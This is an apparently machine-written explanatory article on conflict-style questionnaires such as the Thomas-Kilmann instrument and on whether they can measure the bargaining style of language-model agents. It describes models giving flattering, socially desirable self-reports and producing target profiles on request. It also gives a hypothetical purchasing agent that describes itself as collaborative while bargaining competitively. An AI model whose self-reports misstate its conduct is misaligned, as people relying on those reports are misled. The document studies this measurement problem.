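# Conflict-Style Questionnaires and the Dual-Concern Model Applied to AI Negotiators

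## What are the five conflict styles?

A conflict style is a way of handling a disagreement between parties whose wishes seem incompatible. Psychologists and management trainers usually count five: competing, collaborating, compromising, avoiding and accommodating. People have answered questionnaires about their own styles since the 1960s. The best known is the Thomas-Kilmann Conflict Mode Instrument (TKI), in which respondents choose one statement from each of 30 pairs. More recently, researchers have begun to use the same five categories to describe AI systems that bargain.

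A wage dispute shows how the five styles differ. The union wants $16 an hour and management offers $12. A competing union holds out for $16 and threatens to strike. An accommodating union accepts $12, and a compromising one proposes $14. An avoiding union keeps postponing the meeting, so the old wage stays in force. A collaborating union asks what else the two sides could negotiate. The example comes from *Celebrating 40 Years with the TKI Assessment* (Kilmann, 2011), a retrospective by one of the TKI's two designers. In his version, collaboration produces perhaps $13 an hour plus an enforceable plan for better working conditions, flexible hours, a say in decisions and more chances for education, which the workers may value more than another $3 an hour.

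Kilmann does not rank collaborating above the other styles. It takes time, trust and some skill at talking about differences, and he thinks it may be a big waste of time if the wage is the only thing at stake. Avoiding can be sensible when tempers need to cool or when somebody needs more information.

### The two-axis grid

The five styles are positions on a grid whose axes are assertiveness and cooperativeness. Thomas and Kilmann (1978), in *Comparison of Four Instruments Measuring Conflict Behavior*, define assertiveness as trying to satisfy one's own concerns and cooperativeness as trying to satisfy the other party's. The last column of the table gives the names that the psychologists Dean Pruitt and Jeffrey Rubin use in a parallel theory, the dual-concern model.

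| Style | Assertiveness | Cooperativeness | Name in the dual-concern model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing | high | low | contending |
| Collaborating | high | high | problem solving |
| Compromising | middle | middle | (no separate strategy) |
| Avoiding | low | low | inaction |
| Accommodating | low | high | yielding |

The dual-concern model uses two axes rather than one line from selfish to generous because a person can care a great deal about both sides' concerns, or about neither. A single line cannot represent the collaborating union, which wants a good deal for its members that management can also live with.

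Kilmann draws two diagonals across the grid. Along the one from competing through compromising to accommodating, the parties divide a pie of fixed size. In his arithmetic, a party that competes takes 100 percent of the pie, one that accommodates takes none, and a compromise may be 50/50 or 75/25, but the shares always add up to 100. Along the other diagonal, from avoiding to collaborating, the total changes. When the parties bring in more of what they care about, both may get everything they need, which he writes as 100/100, though few real disputes allow this ideal.

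### From the managerial grid to the TKI

The grid began as a theory of management. In 1964 Robert Blake and Jane Mouton rated managers from 1 to 9 on two concerns, one for production and one for people, and named the resulting styles by their coordinates, so a "5,5" manager is in the middle. They also wrote the first questionnaire on the five ways of handling conflict. It had one statement for each style, and managers picked the one that fitted them best. Kilmann writes in *A Brief History of the Thomas-Kilmann Conflict Mode Instrument* that more than 90 percent of managers ranked themselves highest on collaborating and lowest on avoiding, while their subordinates experienced them very differently. Kilmann is describing a rival product, but the five statements could easily have invited flattering answers, because one sounded much better than the rest.

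Kenneth Thomas, then a young assistant professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, had run into the problem in his doctoral research. He first changed the grid's axes from production and people, which are a manager's concerns, to one's own concerns and the other party's. This made the grid fit any two parties in a dispute. He and Ralph Kilmann, then a doctoral student, drafted a new questionnaire in 1971, which Xicom published in 1974. Each of its 30 items pairs two statements that people find about equally flattering. One item pairs getting all concerns into the open immediately with postponing the issue to think it over. A respondent's score for a style is the number of times he or she chose it.

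Thomas and Kilmann compared their questionnaire, the TKI, with three older ones and found that they were not all designed to measure the same thing. Jay Hall's was designed to measure a style in the full sense, a coherent pattern of motives, intentions and behavior, while the TKI was designed to measure only a specific intention. For accommodation, Hall's items are about a motive, keeping conflict from threatening a relationship, whereas the TKI's are about an intention, attending only to what the other person wants. A third questionnaire, by Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch, came close to equating accommodation with a gentle manner.

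Negotiation teachers soon adopted the TKI. G. Richard Shell, a professor at the Wharton School, published his research and teaching notes on it in *Bargaining Styles and Negotiation* (2001), and later built his own assessment around the same five names. *Conflict Styles and Bargaining Styles*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, lists the two among the most widely used frameworks in the field. Shell warns students that negotiators tend to assume the other side shares their own style, so a competitive bargainer may take a counterpart who shares information freely for a fool or a liar. He has students assess their own style with a questionnaire, but advises them to judge a counterpart's by starting with a small issue and watching whether the other side returns concessions and shares information.

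### The dual-concern model

Pruitt and Rubin used Blake and Mouton's grid for a different purpose, to predict what a negotiator will do next. *Strategic Choice in Negotiation* (Pruitt, 1983) describes four strategies. Problem solving means looking for an alternative that both parties can accept, contending means trying to force one's will on the other party, yielding means lowering one's own basic aspirations, and inaction means doing as little as possible. A negotiator's choice among them depends on the strength of two concerns, one for their own outcome and one for the other party's.

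Pruitt and Rubin give the example of a married couple planning a holiday, which Dallas Baptist University's *Conflict and Peacemaking* retells. Peter Colger wants to spend two weeks at a quiet mountain lodge, and his wife Mary prefers a busy seaside resort. Peter can contend by arguing for the mountains and even threatening to go alone. He can look for a place that would suit them both, or yield and go to the sea. He can also do nothing and hope the disagreement goes away, or withdraw and take no holiday at all. The five-style grid counts both doing nothing and withdrawing as avoiding, though stalling and leaving put the other side in quite different positions.

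The two traditions disagree about compromise. Thomas and Kilmann treat it as a fifth style in the middle of the grid. *A Test of the Dual Concern Theory and Power Differential Effect*, a doctoral dissertation by Shearman (2004), reports that Pruitt and Rubin saw no need for this fifth style. They thought a compromise results from half-hearted or failed problem solving, or from both sides simply yielding. Evert van de Vliert and Hugo Prein placed compromise between collaborating and accommodating. In later work with Peter Carnevale, Pruitt attributed it to high concern for the other party and moderate concern for oneself.

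The questionnaires do little to settle this. Thomas and Kilmann had 86 graduate management students fill in all four instruments, and the compromise scores hardly agreed from one instrument to another, with correlations from -0.07 to 0.24, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This is partly because the items are worded differently. Hall's items for compromise mostly describe pushing for what one wants but stopping short of giving offence, while most of the TKI's describe looking for a middle position. This matters when labelling a $14 settlement, which may reflect a stable preference for the middle or may only mean that neither side thought to ask about anything besides the wage.

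The traditions also differ in how changeable they take a style to be. The TKI asks what a person usually does, and Kilmann describes the result as a set of habits, some overused and some neglected, which training can shift. In the dual-concern model, strategy follows from motives, which a situation can change within minutes. Shearman lists ways experimenters have done this. To raise concern for oneself, they set negotiators a high minimum or made them answer to the people they represented. To raise concern for the other party, they told negotiators to cooperate, put them in a good mood, or let them expect to meet the same counterpart again. The same person should then contend in one condition and solve problems in another. People also bring lasting dispositions, which the model allows for but does not require.

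In addition to the two concerns, Pruitt says, negotiators weigh how feasible each strategy looks and how serious its drawbacks seem. *Conditions Influencing Strategic Choice During Conflict* (2014), a Carnegie Mellon University course guide, lists a dozen such considerations. For example, trust makes problem solving more likely, and time pressure makes yielding more likely. Experimental evidence is mixed on whether the two concerns produce the strategies as the theory predicts. *A Test of the Motivations Underlying Choice of Conflict Strategies* (Sorenson, Morse and Savage, 1999) found the expected pattern for competing and accommodating but not for the other three styles.

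### Negotiation and the outside option

De Dreu (2014) defines negotiation as communication between parties who aim to settle what they see as a conflict of interests, so not every conflict is a negotiation. De Dreu also points out that the parties' motives are always mixed, because each prefers some agreement to none but also wants the agreement that suits it best.

In a distributive negotiation, one side's gain is the other's loss. Haggling over a single price is the standard example, and the wage dispute is another as long as it is only about wages. An integrative negotiation covers several issues, and trading one issue for another can leave both sides better off. Suppose the union gives 60 points to flexible hours and 40 to the wage, while management gives 60 to the wage and 40 to keeping fixed hours. If they meet halfway on both issues, each side gets 50 points. If the union gets its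 way on hours and management on the wage, each gets 60. Negotiators call this logrolling, which means conceding a lot on what matters less and standing firm on what matters more. It works only if the two sides discover that their priorities differ, and they often don't. De Dreu attributes this partly to a habit of assuming that the other side has the same priorities. Shearman's experiment used a role-play with a fully integrative solution built in, and only about 12 percent of the pairs found it.

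The terms of a deal are limited evidence of a negotiator's conflict style. In a purely distributive negotiation, the two sides have no issues to trade against each other, so even a negotiator with strong concern for both sides can do little except pick a number, and the result will look like compromise.

A party's outside option is what it gets if there is no deal, so it sets the worst deal worth accepting. Suppose the union's members could earn $13 an hour elsewhere and management could hire replacements at $15. Any wage between those figures is better for both sides than no deal. A union that turns down $12.50 is not being especially assertive, since its members would earn more by leaving. If the only other jobs in town paid $11, turning down $12.50 would risk a lower wage and be much better evidence of a competing style.

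A good outside option may also change a negotiator's style, though sources differ on how. De Dreu lists better alternatives as one of the conditions that raise concern for oneself. On the grid, that should lead to problem solving when concern for the other party is high and to contending when it is low. The Carnegie Mellon guide links a better outside option only to contending, because of the power it gives the negotiator.

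### Four senses of an agent's style

In bargaining, a language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, to negotiate by exchanging messages and offers. Its user or an experimenter writes a prompt that sets out the agent's role, what each possible deal is worth to it and usually its outside option. The agent then proposes terms to the other side, which may be a person or another agent. The exchange continues until one side accepts or leaves, or the rounds run out.

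Even with people, Kilmann had to separate intention, behavior and outcome. He writes that intentions are elusive and that people sometimes work out their motives only after the encounter. He therefore prefers to name the style by whose needs were met. That is convenient, but the outcome also depends on the other party, so a union that fought for $16 and lost would count as accommodating. The offers it made along the way are better evidence of what it was doing than the outcome is.

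Kilmann also distinguishes which style a person chooses from how they carry it out. In one of his examples, a woman tells her colleagues they must sit down with her and share their deepest concerns, or she will stop supporting their priorities. Another woman asks her colleagues for help and invites them to tell her what matters most to them. Both are collaborating by the TKI's definitions, although the first sounds like a bully.

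An agent can have a conflict style in more senses than a person can, because someone can also instruct it to have one. Suppose a company's agent is buying office chairs, and its prompt tells it to be collaborative, which makes collaborating its instructed style. If it takes the TKI before the talks, it picks mostly collaborating statements, so its self-reported style is collaborating as well. In its messages, it thanks the seller and expresses sympathy about thin margins, so someone who read only the words would also call it collaborating, or perhaps accommodating. But its behavioral style, which shows in its offers, concessions, acceptances and exits, is competing, because it opens at $80 a chair, moves to $81 and then $81.50, and never asks whether accepting a later delivery date would earn a discount.

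## How are the questionnaires scored, and can a model take them?

When the chair-buying agent takes the TKI, each of its 30 choices adds a point to one of the five styles, which the TKI's designers call modes.

### The arithmetic of the TKI

The five modes form ten pairs, and Thomas and Kilmann used each pair three times, making 30 items. Each mode is in four of the pairs, so it appears in 12 items and can score from 0 to 12. Each item adds one point to one mode's score, so the five scores always add up to 30. In *FAQs About the TKI Assessment*, Kilmann defends making people choose between two modes by arguing that nobody can use both at once in a real conflict. He thinks a longer questionnaire would tire people out and gain little accuracy.

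Suppose a respondent scores 2 on competing, 10 on collaborating, 9 on compromising, 3 on avoiding and 6 on accommodating. The 10 means that the respondent chose the collaborating statement in ten of its 12 comparisons. It doesn't show strong concern for both sides, even though collaborating stands for that in the dual-concern model, because each choice depends only on the difference in appeal between two statements. Someone for whom collaborating has an appeal of 90 out of 100 and compromising 80 will make the same choice as someone for whom the figures are 20 and 10. Adding the same amount to the appeal of all five modes changes no answers. This profile could therefore belong to a person who cares intensely about every dispute, or to one who hardly cares about any and finds collaborating the least bothersome way to handle them.

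Psychologists call such scores ipsative, meaning that they only rank traits within one respondent. In *Which Conflict Mode Is Used Most Frequently?*, Kilmann explains that a person who scores 10 on competing may compete less often than a person who scores 8, if the second person has many more conflicts. He calls comparing their raw scores "comparing apples to oranges". This limitation is a problem for testing the dual-concern model with the TKI, because the model starts from amounts of concern.

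The fixed total also makes the mode scores depend on each other. A respondent who starts picking more collaborating statements must lose points on other modes, even if he or she is as willing to compete as before. If one mode scores 12, no other can score above 9, because each pair of modes appears together in three items and the respondent can pick only one statement per item.

As a baseline, suppose a respondent flips a coin for every item. Each mode appears in 12 items, so its average score is 12 × ½ = 6. Each item contributes a variance of ¼, which gives a total variance of 3 and a standard deviation of √3, or about 1.73. Any two modes share three items, and a point for one mode on a shared item means no point for the other. The covariance is therefore 3 × (−¼) = −0.75, and dividing by the variance of 3 gives a correlation of −0.25. If a researcher finds this correlation between competing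 and collaborating, the scoring rule alone is enough to explain it.

The example profile is unusual by this baseline. A coin-flipper scores 10 or more on any given mode about 2 percent of the time, and 2 or less equally often. But because there are five modes, up to 19 percent of coin-flip questionnaires could contain at least one score that extreme, so one such score from a single administration is weak evidence.

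### Why the statements come in pairs

Thomas and Kilmann accepted these drawbacks because they were more worried that people would choose the answers that made them look good. According to Kilmann, the social desirability of the modes, meaning how good their statements make a person look, accounted for 88 percent of the variance in average mode scores on Blake and Mouton's questionnaire, 92 percent on Lawrence and Lorsch's and 96 percent on Hall's. One could have predicted a group's average profile quite well from social desirability alone, without knowing how its members handled conflict.

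The TKI pairs equally flattering statements to reduce the effect of social desirability, and finding those pairs took repeated testing. Some statements appear several times because they match more than one alternative, and others reappear with slightly different wording to keep a pair equally flattering. Desirability accounted for 17 percent of the variance with the TKI. According to Kilmann, he and Thomas reported this lower figure in 1975, and their main validation paper followed in 1977.

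That is a large improvement, but the designers were evaluating their own product. The finding also concerns averages, and two people can differ in real ways on a questionnaire even when its average scores closely follow desirability. With only five modes to compare, a high correlation is also easy to get. The comparison does support the narrower point that pairing removed most of the advantage collaborating statements had from sounding better.

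### Percentiles and the people behind them

The same raw score means different things on different modes, because people in general pick some modes' statements more often than others'. About a quarter of people score 10 or more on compromising, but only 2 percent would if everyone answered at random. The publisher therefore converts each raw score into a percentile by comparing it with the scores of a large sample of respondents, known as the norm group. The top quarter of the norm group counts as high on a mode, the bottom quarter as low, and the rest as medium. As Kilmann points out, this means that 25 percent of Americans are high on competing by design.

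Percentiles compare people, which Kilmann warns against doing with raw scores. A high percentile for competing means that the respondent prefers competing to the other styles more often than most people do, but it doesn't measure how strong that preference is.

The first norm group, in 1974, consisted of 339 middle and upper managers, mostly white men. In 2007 the TKI's new publisher, CPP, replaced it with 4,000 men and 4,000 women from a pool of 59,000 who had taken the test online, chosen to represent the American workforce. Of the 15 score ranges (high, medium and low for five modes), seven stayed the same and eight changed by a single point. The example profile's 9 on compromising was a high score under the old norms, where the high range began at 9, but is a medium score under the new ones, where the high range begins at 10.

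Kilmann concludes that one set of norms is enough for everybody, but Thomas, who designed the questionnaire with him, was less sure. Thomas, Fann Thomas and Schaubhut (2008), in *Conflict styles of men and women at six organization levels*, compared 200 men and 200 women at each level, from entry jobs to top executives. Men scored higher on competing at every level, and both sexes were more assertive at higher levels. The researchers took this to suggest that several sets of norms would be useful. The largest data set supports Kilmann's conclusion. Blackburn (2020), in *Conflict styles, gender and leadership*, analysed results from 462,883 people who took the TKI online between 2004 and 2019. Gender made its biggest difference on competing, where it explained about 2 percent of the variance and the average man and woman differed by less than a third of a standard deviation. CPP also tested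 6,168 people in 16 countries and found norms close to the American ones, although eight of the national samples had fewer than 200 people.

### Rating scales let a respondent agree with everything

In the ROCI-II, which the management scholar Afzalur Rahim published in 1983, respondents rate 28 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) instead of choosing between pairs. Seven statements describe integrating, which is Rahim's name for collaborating. Six describe obliging (accommodating), five dominating (competing), six avoiding and four compromising. The score for a style is the average rating of its statements, so it doesn't depend on the other four scores. Someone who strongly agrees with every statement gets the top score of 5 on every style, which is impossible on the TKI.

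Because the ROCI-II uses ratings, it can distinguish a person who rates both integrating and dominating high from one who rates both low, whereas the TKI could give the two of them the same scores. But a row of fives may come from strong feelings about conflict or from a habit of agreeing. The DUTCH test, another questionnaire about the five styles, uses ratings of frequency. In the version that *Self-Assessment* (2024) reproduces, respondents mark how often they do each thing, from "not at all" to "almost always".

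Kilmann thinks that rating scales bring back a problem from the 1960s, because respondents can rate the attractive statements high and the unattractive ones low. He sells a competing product, but his objection is reasonable, and it applies especially to language models.

### Has anyone given one of these questionnaires to a model?

Nobody seems to have published a language model's scores on the TKI, the ROCI-II or the DUTCH test, or compared such scores with how the same model bargains.

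The closest work to giving a model the TKI is *Pancasila-Dilemmas* (2026), which tested models on value dilemmas based on Pancasila, Indonesia's state philosophy. In one part of the study, models answered the dilemmas in their own words, and GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers into the TKI's five categories. Human answers were spread fairly evenly, with collaborating the most common. Most models gave mainly collaborating answers, often more than 75 percent, and GPT-5.4, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3-Max leaned that way most strongly. Two regional models, SeaLLMs-v3-7B and Sahabat-AI, produced more avoiding and competing answers and came closer to the human spread. These results show how another model classified the models' written solutions. The models made no forced choices and had nobody to bargain with.

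We have to use models' answers to other questionnaires and to multiple-choice tests to infer how they would answer the real questionnaires. Those answers have several known faults, each of which would affect a TKI score in a specific way.

### A preference for the first or second option

Language models sometimes choose an option because of its place in the list or the letter in front of it. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) reports a test in which Phi-3-mini, a small model, had to say what type of energy a radiator gives off, with the four options in four different orders. It answered A every time, so it was right only when "heat" came first. The model had some knowledge of the right answer, because in the three orders it got wrong, it still gave "heat" probabilities of 0.44, 0.44 and 0.32, against 0.56, 0.56 and 0.68 for the option in position A.

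Larger models show less order bias, but they still show some. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a study of when models change their verdicts, asked each question 33 times, 12 of them with the options reversed. Overall, the models leaned toward the first option by 2.1 percentage points, and in 83 percent of cases a model gave the same answer all 33 times. GPT-5-mini was much less consistent, leaning toward the first option by about 16 points when it restated its view in open form and toward the last by about 13 points in a forced choice. *CCD-Bench* (2025), which gave 17 models ten options for each of 2,182 cultural dilemmas, found a mild preference for the first position that became negligible overall once the order was balanced.

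*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values, reviews the wider dispute over whether models favour early or late options, and whether an option's letter or its position causes this. Researchers agree that the effect can be large. Neither telling a model that the order is random nor having it reason step by step removes the effect. For models that return only text, the only remaining remedy is to ask again with the options in a different order.

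On the TKI, an extreme version of this bias would be very hard to notice. The *Conflict Resolution Questionnaire* (2023), a close copy of the TKI on a Texas A&M University System website, includes a scoring key in which each mode's statements are option A in exactly six of their 12 items. A model that always answers A, or always answers B, therefore scores 6 on every mode. Kilmann regards a more balanced profile as a good result of conflict training, but a model could get a perfectly balanced one without reading the statements.

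The 20-item *Thomas-Kilmann Conflict Mode Instrument (Variant)*, posted on a University of Nevada, Las Vegas course website, lacks this symmetry. Each mode appears eight times, but not equally often in each position.

| Mode | 30 items, always A | 30 items, always B | 20 items, always A | 20 items, always B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing | 6 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Collaborating | 6 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Compromising | 6 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
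| Avoiding | 6 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Accommodating | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

On the short version of the questionnaire, a model that always answered A would appear to favor collaborating and avoiding, while one that always answered B would appear to favor competing and compromising.

Real models are more likely to have a partial bias. Suppose a model chooses by position on a random half of the 30 items and by content on the other half, and would match the example profile if it chose by content alone. Each expected score is then halfway between the content-only score and 6. Competing rises from 2 to 4, collaborating falls from 10 to 8, compromising falls from 9 to 7.5, avoiding rises from 3 to 4.5 and accommodating stays at 6. So on the full questionnaire, position bias makes a model look more moderate than it is. The effect may be worse than on ordinary tests, because Thomas and Kilmann paired statements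 so that neither would be obviously more appealing, and a slight preference for one position can decide a close choice.

Giving the questionnaire a second time with each pair reversed helps only if the researcher compares the answers item by item. A model that always picks A scores 6 on every mode both times, so its scores look perfectly consistent even though it chose the other statement in all 30 items the second time.

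The order of a rating scale can also affect a model's answers. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the response scale moved a small model's average survey answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the ROCI-II's five-point scale, that would be 0.8 of a point, enough to turn a neutral answer into agreement.

### Desirable for a person, desirable for an assistant

Thomas and Kilmann matched their statements for people in the early 1970s, who might find it equally respectable to stand firm and to be tactful. Companies train assistant models on ratings that reward helpful and inoffensive replies, so such a model may be much more likely to choose the tactful statement. Its score would then partly measure that training, just as managers' scores on the older questionnaires partly measured their wish to look good.

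In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models seven questionnaires on personality, morality and attitudes, though none on conflict. On the rating scales, most of the models described themselves as high in agreeableness, fairness and concern for others and low in dominance and willingness to do harm. The models did differ, with Kimi-K2 scoring highest on dominance. Each model's scores varied little from run to run, so they contain little noise, but this consistency doesn't establish what the scores measure.

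The best evidence that pairing can help comes from Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*. They assigned 50 invented personalities to each of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each personality answered a questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits twice, once honestly and once with instructions to make the best possible impression. When the models rated each statement separately, the instruction to impress shifted scores significantly in the flattering direction in all 45 combinations of model and trait. The researchers then put the same 60 statements into 30 pairs of nearly equal desirability and had the models mark which statement in each pair was more accurate, and by how much. Only four of the 45 shifts remained significant. The scores matched the assigned personalities somewhat less closely than before,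 although most correlations stayed above 0.5.

This is encouraging for the TKI's basic idea, but the result cannot be applied to the TKI itself. Okada and colleagues had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how desirable each statement was, then paired only statements whose ratings differed by at most 0.18 on a nine-point scale. Nobody has published such ratings for the TKI's pairs. They also avoided ipsative scores by using item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate a trait from the pattern of answers. Their version assumes that each statement has a hidden appeal that depends on the respondent's traits, and it treats each answer as a comparison of two appeals. This allows comparisons between respondents, which the TKI's simple count does not. Finally, their experiment tested whether models can fake answers on request. A model that already gives the ideal assistant's answers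 when told to be honest would show no shift and could be mistaken for unbiased.

Models also leave items unanswered. Shao and colleagues got no valid answer to 13 percent of items even after repeated attempts, with rates from 2 percent for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite to 38 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2. Missing answers were most common on self-description items, such as how outgoing or emotionally stable one is, and rare on items about dominance or harm. The TKI asks respondents what they typically do, so models may well skip some of its items too. At 13 percent, a model would skip four of the 30 items, so its scores would add up to 26 and neither the norms nor the coin-flip baseline would apply.

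### Public scoring keys

Thomas and Kilmann left their questionnaire out of the 1977 paper because they had signed a contract with a publisher. Copies got out anyway. The *Conflict Resolution Questionnaire* and the 20-item variant both stand on open university websites together with their keys, and so does a version of the DUTCH test. Companies train language models on large parts of the web, so a model may well have seen the items, the key and many articles about what a good profile looks like. (The copies are not always accurate. In item 8, the *Conflict Resolution Questionnaire* prints a compromising statement where its key expects a collaborating one, so a respondent who prefers compromise there gets a point for collaborating.)

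*Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models for knowledge of four well-known questionnaires, none of them about conflict. When asked which trait an item measures, the models averaged 0.94, where 1 is perfect and guessing among five traits gives 0.2. When told to answer in a way that would produce a particular score, GPT-5 missed it by 0.10 points on average, whereas random answers on a five-point scale miss by 1.73.

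Their evidence that models remember the actual items is weaker. The models' attempts to reproduce items from memory were, on average, no more similar to the originals (0.31) than a plain definition of the trait was (0.32), though GPT-5 scored 0.56. A model can also infer that an item about being talkative measures extraversion without having memorized the questionnaire.

For the TKI, the distinction may not matter much. Any model that can explain the five styles can probably tell which statement in a pair is the competing one. It can then produce whatever profile the prompt seems to call for, with or without a leaked key. People who know the theory can do this too, but most people who take the TKI are seeing it for the first time.

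### Whom to compare a model with, and in what role

If a model scores 9 on compromising, the percentile table places it in the middle range of American workers, which is true as a description of its answers. The TKI's reports also use percentiles to suggest that a person relies on a mode too much or too little, but there is no reason to think a purchasing agent should have the same mix of habits as the American workforce.

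A norm group of models would be hard to assemble because a thousand runs of one model don't count as a thousand respondents. It is also unclear how many respondents a family of related models counts as, since Shao and colleagues found that two Claude models gave nearly the same profile while two Gemini models differed clearly. For now, the coin-flip baseline is the safer comparison. A researcher who has first dealt with position bias can at least use it to tell whether the answers differ from chance.

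The TKI's standard instructions name no particular situation, and trainers are supposed to tell people to average over all situations in their lives. In *Mastering the Thomas-Kilmann Conflict Mode Instrument (TKI)*, Kilmann (2023) recalls that someone in the audience always asks whether to think of home or work. In the late 1970s he began changing the instructions to name one setting, and later he had people take the test twice, once for conflicts inside their organization and once for conflicts everywhere else. The two sets of results usually differed. Employees low in the hierarchy relied heavily on avoiding and accommodating inside the organization but were fairly assertive outside it. Kilmann gives no figures for these differences. The ROCI-II also distinguishes between settings, with separate forms for conflicts with a boss, with subordinates and with peers.

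A person can try to average over a lifetime of conflicts, but a model has no such record to consult, and its role comes from the prompt. In the experiment by Okada and colleagues, the models' answers followed the personalities assigned in the prompts, as the researchers intended. A negotiating agent's answers therefore partly reflect its prompt. If the chair-buying agent takes the TKI with its purchasing prompt in place, the instruction to be collaborative will probably determine many of the 30 choices. If it takes the test without that prompt, the answers come from a general-purpose assistant that has no purchasing role.

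## Do the questionnaires predict what people do in conflict?

When the chair-buying agent answers the TKI like a collaborator and then bargains competitively, its description of itself doesn't match its behavior. People show the same kind of mismatch, so a fair judgment of the model depends on how large the mismatch is in people. Psychologists have compared people's style scores with their retest scores, their teammates' impressions of them and their behavior in negotiations.

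### Do people get the same score twice?

A score that changes every month cannot predict much. Thomas and Kilmann gave their graduate students all four conflict questionnaires twice, four weeks apart, and compared the two sets of scores for 76 students. The retest column below gives the correlation between students' first and second TKI scores. Coefficient alpha measures how consistently respondents answer the 12 items for each style.

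| Style | Alpha | Four-week retest |
|---|---|---|
| Competing | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Collaborating | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Compromising | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Avoiding | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Accommodating | 0.43 | 0.62 |

The TKI's average retest correlation of 0.64 was the highest of the four questionnaires. Jay Hall's averaged 0.55, Lawrence and Lorsch's 0.50 and Blake and Mouton's 0.39. Blake and Mouton's single statement on compromise had a correlation of only 0.14, so a student's first answer barely predicted the second.

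Even with the TKI's retest correlations, one person's score can change a lot between sittings. The standard deviation of the change is the standard deviation of the scores times √(2 × (1 − r)), where r is the retest correlation. Compromising scores typically have a standard deviation of about 2.1, so the change has a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. A respondent who scores 9 on compromising, a medium score under the current norms, could easily score 10 or 11 a month later and count as high without any change in habits.

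Alpha compares the variance of a style's total score with the sum of the variances of its 12 items:

α = (12/11) × (1 − sum of item variances ÷ variance of the total)

For someone who flips a coin on every item, both variances are 3 and alpha is 0. If people who pick one competing statement tend to pick the others, their totals spread out and alpha rises toward 1. Only competing reaches 0.7, the minimum researchers often ask for. The alpha of 0.43 for accommodating implies that accommodating items correlate at about 0.06 on average, so a person who chooses the accommodating statement in one pair is hardly more likely than anyone else to choose it in another.

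Thomas defended these figures in correspondence that Ma (2007) reports in *Competing or Accommodating?*. He argued that because every TKI item makes people choose between two styles, each style could account for only half of an item's variance even in a perfect questionnaire, and no item could correlate with its style's score at more than about 0.7. This is correct, but it explains little of the shortfall. Two items that each correlate at 0.7 with the same trait correlate at about 0.5 with each other, and 12 such items would have an alpha of about 0.92. The TKI's average alpha was 0.60 in Thomas and Kilmann's sample and 0.58 in Ma's.

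The questionnaires can also give the same person different styles. The TKI's competing score correlated moderately with the competing scores on the other three questionnaires (0.35 to 0.59), but its collaborating score correlated with theirs at only 0.21 to 0.23. A student who ranked as highly collaborative on one questionnaire could easily be average on another.

Measurement error in a questionnaire does not rule out useful prediction. A score's correlation with any other measure cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability, so the limit for a reliability of 0.64 is 0.8. Measurement error in the questionnaire alone would therefore not be enough to explain a near-zero correlation between scores and conduct.

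### What teammates and friends observe

Teammates' ratings are a useful check on self-ratings because teammates have seen the person in disagreements. Ben‐Yoav and Banai (1992), in *Measuring Conflict Management Styles*, asked 133 business undergraduates, who were playing a management simulation in small teams, to rate themselves and all their teammates on both the TKI and the ROCI-II. The ROCI-II had the higher internal consistency. Self-ratings and peer ratings agreed more closely on the TKI for competing and avoiding, but more closely on the ROCI-II for collaborating and compromising. The two questionnaires agreed only modestly with each other. How well self-ratings match peer ratings therefore depends partly on the questionnaire, which is a problem if both are supposed to measure the same five styles.

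*Predictive Validity of the MODE Conflict Instrument* (Kabanoff, 1987) tested whether TKI scores predict later behavior. In the study, 63 MBA students took the TKI, then called the MODE, along with several personality questionnaires. A year later, Kabanoff obtained ratings of how much each student had used the five styles during that year and found little association between the ratings and the TKI scores.

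A study of 63 people would miss a true correlation of 0.2 about two times in three, so Kabanoff's result does not exclude a weak link. The study also used ratings of a year's conduct, which are not the same as the conduct itself. But several of the personality measures did correlate with the ratings, so the ratings contained real information about the students that the TKI did not capture.

One possible reason is that questions about a general style are too vague. Davis, Schoenfeld and Flores (2018), in *Predicting conflict acts using behavior and style measures*, had college students fill in a style questionnaire and a questionnaire about specific behaviors. A friend of each student filled in both about the student, and the students and friends reported which conflict actions occurred over 60 days. Both questionnaires were significantly related to those actions, but the behavior questionnaire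 made the larger unique contribution to predicting them, whether the answers came from the students or their friends.

The comparison may somewhat favor the behavior questionnaire. Its questions and the outcome both concern particular acts, and the people who supplied the predictions also reported the outcomes later, from memory. Somebody who thinks of a friend as hot-tempered may remember the shouting and forget the quiet talks. Still, Davis and colleagues seem right to advise that a questionnaire meant to predict behavior should ask about behavior.

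### From stated style to actual bargaining

The TKI is a poor predictor even of what people expect to do in one particular dispute. In a master's thesis, *Generalized conflict styles as predictors of specific conflict responses*, Hall (1977) gave workers at a Montana plywood plant the TKI and a short story about a dispute at work. The other party was a peer or a superior, and the issue was important or trivial. The workers wrote down what they would probably do, and graduate students sorted the answers into categories.

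Among the 64 workers who completed everything, the score for each style explained 7 percent of the variance in matching answers for competing, 6 percent for accommodating, 2 percent for collaborating and 1 percent for avoiding. All the TKI scores together explained 16 percent for accommodating answers and between 3 and 12 percent for the other categories, while random numbers in their place would have explained about 6 percent on average. The first two coders agreed on only 68 percent of the answers, and such rough sorting would have weakened any real link. But changing habits can't explain the weak results, because the workers filled in the whole booklet in one sitting of about fifteen minutes.

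Johnson and Hall (2018), in *Validity of self-reported conflict handling preferences and the role of self-enhancement*, tested how well scores on the DUTCH test predict written choices and live behavior. In one study, the scores predicted four of the five styles that people chose in nine written scenarios. In another, with 68 people, they predicted three of the five. But when 56 pairs acted out a conflict, only the score for forcing, the DUTCH test's version of competing, predicted what people did. The test therefore predicts other written answers reasonably well but predicts behavior with a live opponent poorly.

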